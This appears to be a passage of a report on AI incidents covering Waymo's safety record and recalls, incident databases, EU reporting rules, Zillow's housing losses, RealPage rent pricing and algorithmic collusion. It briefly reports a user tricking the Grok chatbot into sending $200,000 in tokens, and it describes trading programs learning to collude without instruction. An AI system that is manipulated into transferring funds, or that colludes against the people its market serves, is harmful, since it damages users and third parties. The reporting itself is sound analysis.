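The totals in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals are calculated from the counts in the table using the Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates. They do not include any uncertainty in the human figures.

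Waymo's cars avoided the most injury crashes at intersections, where they had 15 compared with an expected 404. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. These include cases where another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

### Disputes about the baseline

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as many old cars. Sober, attentive people in new cars would be a tougher standard, but nobody has good figures for how far they drive. Even if excluding the worst drivers halved the human rate, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 512, and Waymo's 183 would still be 64% lower. Swiss Re and Waymo also compared Waymo's claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries.

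Another dispute is about unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so it raises the crash figure for human drivers to include them. The 32% is a national estimate and may not fit these cities. Without the correction, the expected number would be about 696 and the reduction about 74%.

Leaving out San Francisco lowers the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 73%. The city accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, because Waymo gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive most. In Los Angeles, the reduction is 65%.

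The comparison could favour Waymo in ways that are harder to quantify. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car may have contributed, because police data don't count such vehicles either. Its cars sometimes travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt, although the similar reduction in airbag crashes suggests this is not the main reason for fewer injuries. The count of serious injuries depends on police reports that Waymo may not yet have obtained. Waymo also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of its five cities gets much snow.

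Critics also point out that Waymo has driven less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This is a weak objection for injuries, because the uncertainty depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo has had, and the differences between its injury rates and those of human drivers are large. The objection is much stronger for deaths, because at the national rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo therefore doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths.

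The comparison is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on surface streets in these cities. It excludes freeways, so it does not show how safe the cars are there.

### Floods, rail tracks and closed lanes

Several of Waymo's most publicized failures in 2026 were mistakes that a competent human driver would rarely make. In January a robotaxi drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix and its passenger got out, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which lists new entries in the AI Incident Database. In March another robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

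On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a waterway. Since the car had detected the water, the failure was in how Waymo had designed the car's response.

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that the software failed to recognize the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

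Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated its software and resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo responded that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything at the construction site.

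Waymo then paused all its US freeway trips, which it had offered in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Days after California's freeway ban, it issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where the car may go.

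| Waymo recall | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Software update |
| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | Avoid roads at risk of flooding; permanent fix in development as of May |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
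| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | None yet, as of 30 November |

Atherton lists an incident in which a robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox crossed into the opposing lane in August 2025. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended Hellobike's robotaxi service after one of its cars struck two pedestrians in December 2025. Neither company publishes a comparison as detailed as Waymo's.

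### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars share their software, so a mistake in one update can cause a correlated failure across the fleet, as the school bus recall shows. The cars have a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus with its stop sign out as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature predated the release and had not previously caused this problem.

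Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. Police had issued 12 citations for the behaviour by mid-November. No car hit anyone, so the injury figures do not reflect the fault, even though all 3,067 vehicles had it.

A low average can also hide a fault that injures people. Suppose a fleet with Waymo's record drives 4 million miles a week, and a bad update adds one injury crash per 100,000 miles for two weeks. The fleet would have about 85 injury crashes instead of five, nearly three times as many as human drivers would have. Yet its lifetime rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.96 per million miles, still about 75% below the human rate. A regulator would have to look at recent crashes, sorted by software version, to notice the problem quickly.

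A shared fault can also stop a whole fleet. Atherton records that Baidu's robotaxis halted in traffic in Wuhan during a system failure, stranding some passengers. In December 2025, a power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

Shared software can also make repairs quick. Waymo updated its whole fleet to correct the school bus fault in 12 days, while the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. But an inadequate fix also reaches every car. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the school bus update had worked, because most of the incidents reported to the agency had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The construction zone update had reached every driverless Waymo car by 29 June, but the cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

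## Incident databases and what they miss, 2020 to 2026

NHTSA knows about most US robotaxi crashes because companies must report them. For most other automated systems, the closest equivalent is a few public databases that people and language models compile, mainly from news articles. The incident totals in these databases have risen quickly, and people often cite them as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous.

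### Reporting in aviation and medicine

The idea of AI incident databases came from aviation. According to the AI Incident Database's website, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because the industry constantly studies its own failures. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok, 2025) describes one source of that knowledge, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and air traffic controllers report their own mistakes and near misses without fear of discipline unless they were grossly negligent. Hospitals have similar systems, mostly voluntary, which also work best when staff don't expect punishment.

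AI incident databases usually include a near miss inside a bank only if a journalist hears about it, whereas aviation databases can include near misses that pilots reported and no outsider noticed.

### How the main records work

| Record | What it covers | Who or what selects cases | How severity is coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Human editors, from reports that anyone can submit | Not in the basic record; researchers have coded some cases |
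| OECD monitor | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) | Language models, from world news | A language model assigns it |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation | Contributors and editors, from public reports | Cases sorted mainly by type of harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Cases already in the AI Incident Database | No selection of its own | A language model scores it from 1 to 5 |

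The AI Incident Database began in 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The harm can be as small as a court filing that a lawyer had to correct. Forecasts, failed laboratory tests and temporary losses of service don't normally qualify.

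A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. Editors can include a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually leave out one that detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database therefore contains little evidence about built-in safeguards that worked, whereas airlines also study small deviations on routine flights.

Editors attach all reports about one event to a single incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent. Two articles with different figures in their headlines, 54 workers treated and 24 sent to hospital, belong to the same incident. The study used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, an average of nearly five per incident.

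The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has automated the work of finding and classifying AI incidents in the news. Its monitor draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. One language model discards groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI, and about ten of them are classified as incidents or hazards. Another model uses three of the articles about each event to write a summary and rate its severity. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) sets out a scale that runs from incident to serious incident to disaster, with separate grades for hazards.

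The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) collection contains over 2,000 real incidents, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). The collection covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so a rule-based system such as Robodebt fits its scope more easily.

The MIT tracker exists because the AI Incident Database has no complete coding of harm. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a detailed coding scheme, but *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 214 incidents had CSET classifications in 2024. Simon Mylius, one of the tracker's developers, told TIME that the lack of structure made it "very, very difficult to see patterns" across the data.

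MIT's *How is AI harming us?* reports that a language model has now classified about 1,600 incidents. The model summarizes each incident, identifies the harms, and rates each kind of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test that compared the model's classifications with the consensus of human experts, but on only 10 incidents, which is far too few to show how reliable the severity scores are. The tracker also adds no new cases, so it cannot confirm a trend in the AI Incident Database.

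### Why the counts differ

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, its highest monthly figure, and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average is about 11 times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025.

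Much of the gap comes from the OECD's wider search. Its software scans news in many languages every day, while the AI Incident Database depends on a few editors and leans towards English-language news and prominent events. The OECD's definition of an incident is also broad, and includes harm to communities and breaches of laws that protect labour and intellectual property.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD also treat later news about an incident differently. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist in January, a regulator opens an inquiry in March and the cyclist sues in June. Editors of the AI Incident Database would record one incident with three reports. The OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. It could therefore count the same collision three times.

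Hazards widen the gap further in some totals. The January peak counts only incidents, but the monitor's overall total of about 17,048, shown on its website in the autumn of 2026, also includes hazards. One hazard, the OECD's *McKinsey Warns Agentic AI Could Cut Global Bank Profits by $170 Billion* (2025), is a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that AI agents could reduce bank profits by up to $170 billion by prompting customers to move their savings to accounts that pay more interest. The AI Incident Database normally excludes forecasts, and this one describes a transfer from banks to their customers.

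### What a rising count shows

The AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 from February to April and 148 from May to July. Atherton warns that these figures partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

Kosovo is the clearest example. After reading reports of AI-generated media around the country's election, Atherton searched older local coverage for cases that foreign media had ignored. As a result, 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Those 15 include 14 of the 25 incidents in Atherton's category of political influence. A similar search elsewhere might have found just as many, so these counts do not mean that Kosovo has an unusual problem with fake videos.

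The quarterly figure is also a poor measure of how many incidents happened in that quarter. Of the 148 incidents, only 56 had recorded dates between May and July 2026. Another 35 were from earlier in the year, 53 were from before 2026, and four had no date.

Forty-one of the older incidents took place in 2025, and adding them would raise Stanford HAI's total for that year from 362 to 403. TechRound (2026) had reported a total of 346 earlier in 2026. Late additions generally make the most recent year look too low, so they cannot explain the rise from 2024 to 2025. More thorough searching and greater press interest in AI could each explain part of the rise.

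Even a real increase in incidents would not show that the systems had become more dangerous. Recorded incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, but nobody measures the use of all AI systems in a common unit, so nobody knows whether the number of incidents per use rose or fell. For this reason, Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting the counts as safety rates.

The OECD (2025) reports that AI incidents have grown in number but fallen as a share of all AI news. This suggests that growing coverage of AI could account for much of the rise, though news articles are a poor measure of exposure. In a survey of businesses by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those businesses, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey doesn't depend on press coverage, but companies may not recognize or admit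 every incident.

The counts are reasonable evidence that publicly reported harm involving AI has increased, but much weaker evidence about any particular kind of system, because the mix of cases has changed.

### What the new incidents involved

Atherton groups the 148 incidents of May to July 2026 mainly by kind of harm. Sorting them by the kind of system named in their titles shows a different pattern.

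| Kind of system | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media (generated images, voices, videos and posts) | 71 | 48% |
| Chatbots, AI agents and other language-model tools | 41 | 28% |
| Non-frontier systems | 28 | 19% |
| Unclear from the title | 8 | 5% |

Even if all eight unclear cases involved non-frontier systems, that share would rise to only 24%. Many image and voice generators are not frontier models either, but in nearly all of the synthetic media cases, the harm came from a person using the generator to deceive, harass or defraud someone, not from an automated decision.

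Robotaxis account for 11 of the 28 non-frontier incidents, and other vehicles and robots account for five. Three involve facial recognition, including two wrongful arrests in the United States and a failure that disrupted access to welfare payments in South Africa. Two involve software that sets fuel prices or rents. The rest include an earthquake warning system, a surgical navigation device and automated moderation on the chat service Discord.

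None of the titles describes an insurance pricing model, a social media feed or a trading error on a stock exchange. A trading bot does appear, but in that incident a user reportedly tricked Grok, a chatbot linked to the bot, into sending $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens.

This quarter was typical. MIT finds that systems for generating images, voices and video now account for about half of the incidents in the whole database. It also finds that the share of incidents caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, but such failures could still have become more common. If they made up 40 of 80 incidents in one year and 90 of 360 in a later year, their share would halve while their number more than doubled.

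### Missing trading errors

Gupta and colleagues searched regulators' websites for trading errors since 2010 that they could attribute to AI-driven systems, and found 20. In December 2024 they looked for these cases in four databases, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and found none.

The four databases include at least one trading event, a flash crash listed in the AI Incident Database. How AI is defined may also explain some of the gap. Many trading programs follow fixed rules, and an editor could reasonably decide that an order router like Knight Capital's was not AI. Leaving it out would be consistent with the database's purpose, but the public would still have no single record of such failures.

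Secrecy is probably more important. Financial firms report errors to their regulators in confidence, and the regulators seldom publish them because they worry about causing panic, exposing trade secrets or helping other traders exploit a weakness. Journalists therefore hear mainly about failures too large to hide.

### Silence in company filings

The SEC filings examined in HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector*, a joint study with the consultancy Oxford Economics, did not fill this gap. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about important losses, but the study found no explicit references to AI incidents. According to Alfi and Cone's *Mapping the unknown* (2026), the researchers searched the SEC's online archive and concentrated on financial services. They found mostly general language about the risks of AI.

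The share of annual reports mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, according to a Maastricht University analysis that the study cites. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 7,800 of the filings companies use to announce major events, and found that about two-thirds of those on AI were overwhelmingly positive.

The lack of explicit references does not show that there were no incidents. A company has to disclose an incident only if it decides the incident is material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. A $50 million loss could ruin a small broker but be immaterial to a bank that earns $50 billion a year. Companies may also describe a failure without mentioning AI. Knight told investors in 2012 that its problem was related to installing trading software.

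Banks' internal loss records suggest that incident databases miss some AI failures. McLemore, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports that US bank holding companies that invest more in AI have higher operational losses relative to their assets. The losses come from fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures, and include rare, severe events. The study does not trace each loss to an AI system, and banks with more complex businesses might both invest more in AI and lose more money.

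### Harms without a date

The AI Incident Database records events, so it captures a car crash much better than years of biased decisions. The spending-based medical score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had no accident or first victim to which an editor could assign a date. A feed that makes millions of people slightly less happy is even harder to record as an event. Under the editors' rules, a study that finds such a pattern without identifying particular events is an "issue" and isn't included in the incident count.

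When editors do include a slow harm, they may give it a placeholder date or none at all. The entry on Motive, a company whose dashboard cameras allegedly collected truck drivers' biometric data without consent, is dated 1 January 2020. The entry on a landlord accused of using RealPage's software to set rents in San Diego has no date.

Each incident also counts once, no matter how many people it affects. The 148 include one in which Google's earthquake alerts reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in Turkey in 2023, and one in which police in Spokane, Washington, reportedly circulated an AI-generated picture of an injured dog. Robodebt, which raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, would also count as one incident.

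Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents harms inside private organizations and those that unfold as "ordinary administration". The benefit systems in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands caused this kind of harm for years before they became well known.

### Voluntary and compulsory records

Databases built from news tend to collect unusual events. Seven of the 148 incidents involve Waymo, including the car in the flood, the one on the rail tracks and another that caught fire after driving over a firework. Only one of the seven titles mentions an injury. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's mandatory crash reports included 183 crashes with an injury, many of them ordinary rear-end collisions. The database therefore gives a poor idea of how people are usually hurt.

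Compulsory reports are better than voluntary databases for calculating incident rates because they include routine cases. But the reporting company may leave out something embarrassing, as Cruise did in 2023, and outsiders learn nothing from reports that stay confidential, as they generally do in finance. Voluntary databases can include systems that no law covers and cases that a company would prefer to hide.

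### The EU's serious-incident duty

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to make reporting compulsory. It requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to tell national authorities about serious incidents. These are incidents that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
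- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A company generally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

The high-risk category includes AI used for credit scoring, for pricing life and health insurance, and for deciding who gets public benefits. Companies were due to start complying with most of the high-risk rules in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The reporting duty applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed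 until these dates too.

Frontier developers must already report incidents. The EU AI Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act followed in January 2026. As TIME notes, both laws require reports of only the most serious incidents. But the EU reporting requirement for AI used in credit scoring and benefit decisions, which already affects millions of people, is still at least a year from taking effect.

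Even then, it will miss many of the kinds of failure that have done the most damage elsewhere. Trading programs and most social media feeds are not on the high-risk list, and cars come mainly under separate vehicle-safety laws. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so a European version of MiDAS or Robodebt could fall outside the duty. A long outage might too, if the disruption was not irreversible.

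The Dutch childcare benefits model learned from data, so a similar system would probably be covered. But the duty would only work if the organization behind the system recognized its own wrongdoing, which the Dutch tax office was slow to do.

### Proposals for a financial register

Gupta and colleagues propose a partly public international register of trading incidents to which only regulators could submit cases. Regulators would report an incident if AI-driven trades moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% above or below its 30-day average. Each entry would give the type of trading system, the size of the disturbance, whether a person was supervising and whether a safety mechanism had activated.

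Their categories of AI system include order routing, so the register could have included Knight's failure, which moved some prices far enough to qualify. But the volume threshold looks too low. Trading volume in a single share often differs from its average by more than 20% when nothing has gone wrong, so regulators would have to decide which of the many days that crossed the threshold were incidents.

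To protect firms' identities, the register would give percentages instead of amounts and leave out all dates and times. This might persuade more regulators to take part, but it would remove much of the register's value. Without dates and times, researchers could not tell whether several programs sold at the same moment, which they need to know to find correlated and interaction failures. They also could not see whether incidents were becoming more frequent, or match entries from two countries that described the same event.

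Gupta and colleagues tested the design on 2,999 invented incidents that software generated from their 20 real ones. The test shows that analysts could process such records, but it cannot show how real markets behave because any pattern in the results may have come from the software.

Strauss and colleagues suggest a simpler change. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to report material cybersecurity incidents under a dedicated heading, and they want a similar heading for AI incidents. Investors could then search filings for an incident's name, date and description. But companies would still decide which incidents were material. Many trading firms and AI suppliers are also private and do not file these reports, so Strauss and colleagues want the disclosure rules to cover large private companies too.

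The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the news articles it collects. Those additions could help most in recording slow administrative harms such as Robodebt, which a tribunal recognized long before most of the public did.

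## Models that set prices and trade, 2021 to 2026

In November 2021 Zillow, a US property website, announced that it had paid too much for thousands of houses. This failure is well documented because the company had to report it to investors. Zillow's shareholders bore most of the cost. In 2024 the US government accused the software company RealPage of helping landlords overcharge tenants.

### Zillow's forecasts

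Zillow launched Zillow Offers in 2018 to buy houses directly from their owners, repair them and resell them. It was one of several "iBuyers", companies that use automated valuations to make a cash offer within hours. Human analysts also contributed to Zillow's offers.

To make money, Zillow had to predict a house's sale price three to six months ahead. On a call with investors, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even. Instead it made 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

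Zillow had tested its approach on historical data, which contained nothing like the pandemic. The housing market froze for a time, and then prices rose faster than ever before. This mismatch, called distribution shift, can cause losses even while prices are rising. If Zillow paid $410,000 for a $400,000 house because it expected a 6% rise, and the price rose only 1%, it would resell the house for $404,000 and lose $6,000 before other costs.

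Zillow was also buying houses much faster than it could sell them. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. It couldn't find enough workers to renovate the houses, so it held them for longer and depended even more on its forecasts.

Accounting rules required Zillow to write down any house it expected to resell for less than it had cost. Suppose it had bought a house for $400,000 and spent $15,000 on repairs. If it now expected to receive $390,000, from a sale price of $410,000 less $20,000 in selling costs, it would record a loss of $25,000 before it had found a buyer.

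Zillow wrote down the roughly 10,000 houses it owned by $304 million, or about $30,000 each, in the third quarter of 2021 (Zillow, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it had not yet received. Resale prices were better than it had expected, and the write-downs for the two quarters totaled $405 million, according to Zillow's *4Q21 Shareholder Letter* (2022). The home-buying division lost $881 million before tax that year, including running costs and interest. Zillow closed the business and cut about a quarter of its staff, roughly 1,600 people.

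Much of this private loss was a transfer. When Zillow paid $25,000 too much for a house, the seller gained $25,000. The loss to society was smaller and included the time houses stood empty before repairs and the time employees spent looking for new jobs.

### Sellers who knew more than the model

A company can lose money using a valuation model that is right on average, because owners decide whether to accept its offers. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between 100 houses and values each at $400,000. Half are worth $420,000, and half are worth $380,000 because of faults only the owners know about. The company offers $388,000 for each. All 50 owners of the worse houses accept, but owners of the better ones accept only if they badly need a quick sale.

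| Owners of better houses who accept | Average value of houses bought | Gain or loss per house |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 50 | $391,400 | +$3,400 |
| 10 of 50 | $386,700 | −$1,300 |
| 5 of 50 | $383,600 | −$4,400 |

Economists call this adverse selection. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, looked for it in sales from five US housing markets between 2013 and 2018. A simple model using a house's recorded features, location and the date explained over 80% of the variation in prices in iBuyers' deals but only 68% in other sales. The rest presumably reflects details such as the view or a neglected house next door, which an owner can see but which are usually missing from an algorithm's data. iBuyers avoided the houses that were hardest to value, and earned their lowest returns when they did buy them.

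A booming market makes the problem worse. iBuyers paid about 3.6% less than other buyers for similar houses, and owners accepted the lower price to avoid waiting about 90 days for a sale. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market where houses sold in about 30 days, almost no owners of good houses accepted the iBuyer's offer. In that simulation, roughly 80% of the houses rated as good on the iBuyer's information were of low quality. In June 2021, the typical house found a buyer within 30 days in 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier.

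This can happen even when the model is fairly accurate. In an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, who worked on the study, puts the danger point at an error of just over 5% of a house's value. Zillow said that only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to it, so its purchases could easily have been weighted towards houses it had overvalued. Zillow has not published data showing how much of its loss came from this selection and how much from poor forecasts of the whole market.

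Management decisions also contributed. Other iBuyers seem to have bought fewer houses in late 2021, while Zillow kept expanding. Investors suing the company allege that it was trying to catch up with its competitors through a program called "Project Ketchup". The U.S. District Court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) summarizes their claim that the program applied "overlays" to Zillow's offer prices to speed up buying. If the claim is true, some of the overpayment was deliberate, and the model's error accounts for less of it. In the Supreme Court, Zillow (2026) challenged the decision to let the investors sue as a group. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2026).

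### RealPage and rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging that it helped landlords raise rents together when they should have been competing.

According to the lawsuit, landlords gave RealPage private data, including the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay. RealPage's models used the data to estimate demand and recommend a price for each available flat. Landlords could set the software to accept some recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers encouraged staff to follow the others. The recommendations came from a mix of these models and written pricing rules.

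This could raise rents because a landlord loses fewer tenants to a rent increase if nearby landlords make the same increase. Suppose a building has 100 flats at $2,000 a month. If its owner alone raises the rent to $2,100, eight tenants leave for cheaper buildings, and monthly income falls from $200,000 to $193,200. If the neighbouring owners also raise their rents by $100, only two tenants leave, and income rises to $205,800. The landlords don't have to speak to each other for this to happen, as long as they all follow the recommendations.

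The President's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that the software cost tenants $3.8 billion in 2023, an average of $70 a month for each affected flat. That implies about 4.5 million flats. The council thought the true cost was probably higher. But the estimate comes from an economic model of how landlords compete, and nobody could observe what the same flats would have cost without the software.

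The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated the rent increase at about $25 a month per flat, which would total about $1.4 billion a year across 4.5 million flats. They also found that landlords with pricing software raised rents more than others when demand was strong and cut them more when it was weak. Some of that is ordinary good management, which a landlord could achieve without competitors' private data.

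RealPage denies that its software fixes prices. It says landlords are free to reject its recommendations and often do, the software sometimes recommends lower rents, and a housing shortage is the cause of high rents. These points would limit the damage but don't rule it out, because recommendations can raise the average rent even if landlords reject half of them.

In November 2025 RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department. It paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. The terms bar its software from using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and any private data used to train its models must be at least 12 months old. A court-appointed monitor is to check compliance.

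In a separate class action by tenants, more than two dozen property companies had agreed by October 2025 to pay over $141 million in total, less than 4% of the government's estimate for 2023 alone. Any overcharge was almost entirely a transfer from tenants to landlords, so it would not appear as a loss in any company's accounts. Zillow had every reason to notice its mistake and stop, but a landlord who profits from software that recommends rents too high for tenants has no such reason.

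### Petrol stations in Germany

The best real-market evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition comes from German petrol stations. German law requires stations to report every price change, so researchers have unusually complete data. Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017.

The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu did not know which stations had bought the pricing software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often or respond more quickly to competitors. Stations might adopt the software because of something that also affects their profits, so the economists used decisions at each brand's headquarters to help isolate the software's effect.

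In the 2020 version of the study, adopting pricing software raised average margins by about 9% at stations with competitors nearby. Stations without competitors gained nothing, which suggests that the software didn't raise margins simply by matching prices to demand better. Where there were only two stations, margins did not change if one adopted the software and rose by about 28% if both did. If a station had been making 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would cost a motorist about €1.10 more on a 50-litre tank.

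Margins started to rise about a year after the software spread. The researchers think the programs needed that long to learn that undercutting a competitor leads to a price war. This explanation fits the timing, but the researchers could not examine the software itself. A fixed rule that quickly matches every price cut could also discourage competitors from cutting prices, without any learning.

In 2026 Kalibrate, which sells fuel-pricing software, faced allegations in California over its effect on what drivers pay. The German results make such an effect plausible, but they involve different software in a different market. Californian petrol has been unusually expensive since 2015, even after allowing for taxes and environmental rules, and economists have not fully explained why. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence against the software. Since January 2026 California has banned companies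 from pressuring others to adopt prices recommended by an algorithm that competitors share.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs could also learn to avoid competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested this in a simulated market. A few traders know what an asset is worth and profit by buying when it is too cheap or selling when it is too expensive. Other investors trade at random or respond only to the price, and a dealer sets the price to keep it near the asset's value without holding too much of the asset.

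Informed traders make more money if they all trade cautiously, because heavy buying raises the price they pay. Suppose two traders can buy an asset that is worth $112 and starts at $100, and each unit that either of them buys raises the price of every unit by $1. If each buys three units, they pay $106 per unit and make $18 each. If each buys four, they pay $108 per unit and make $16 each.

| A buys | B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
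|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | $106 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 | 3 | $107 | $20 | $15 |
| 4 | 4 | $108 | $16 | $16 |

The two traders make the most combined if each buys three, but each then has an incentive to buy a fourth. If both do, they end up with $16. Ordinary competition therefore leads to the bottom row, which is better for everyone else because the price ends up closer to the asset's real value.

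Dou and colleagues gave each trader a simple learning method called Q-learning. The program keeps a score for every action in every situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest score and occasionally tries another. After each trade it adjusts the score. Leaving out the value of future trades, the adjustment looks like this if the program gives its latest result a weight of 10%:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest profit

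The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still earned more than traders competing with each other would. They did so in one of two ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

In quiet markets, the programs learned to punish price moves much larger than cautious trading could explain. They did this by trading aggressively for a while, which lowered everyone's profit. This threat made buying the fourth unit unprofitable. The method needs a quiet market because random trading would otherwise hide who had caused a price change. It also needs prices that don't adjust too efficiently to what the informed traders know.

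In noisy markets, the programs became cautious through a mistake in learning. Suppose both traders in the example are buying four. Program A earns $16 on average, but random trading makes its actual profit either $36 or −$4. Its scores are 16 for buying four and 15 for buying three. One unlucky trade lowers the score for buying four to 14, so A switches to buying three and rarely tries four again. A lucky trade would have raised the score to 18, but A would then have kept buying four until bad luck pushed the score below 15. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. Once program B has also switched after an unlucky trade, both buy three and earn $18.

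Dou and colleagues call these mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both made prices less informative and made it harder for other investors to trade without moving the price. In quiet markets, the extra profits came mainly from investors who respond only to price, and in noisy markets they came mainly from people who traded at random.

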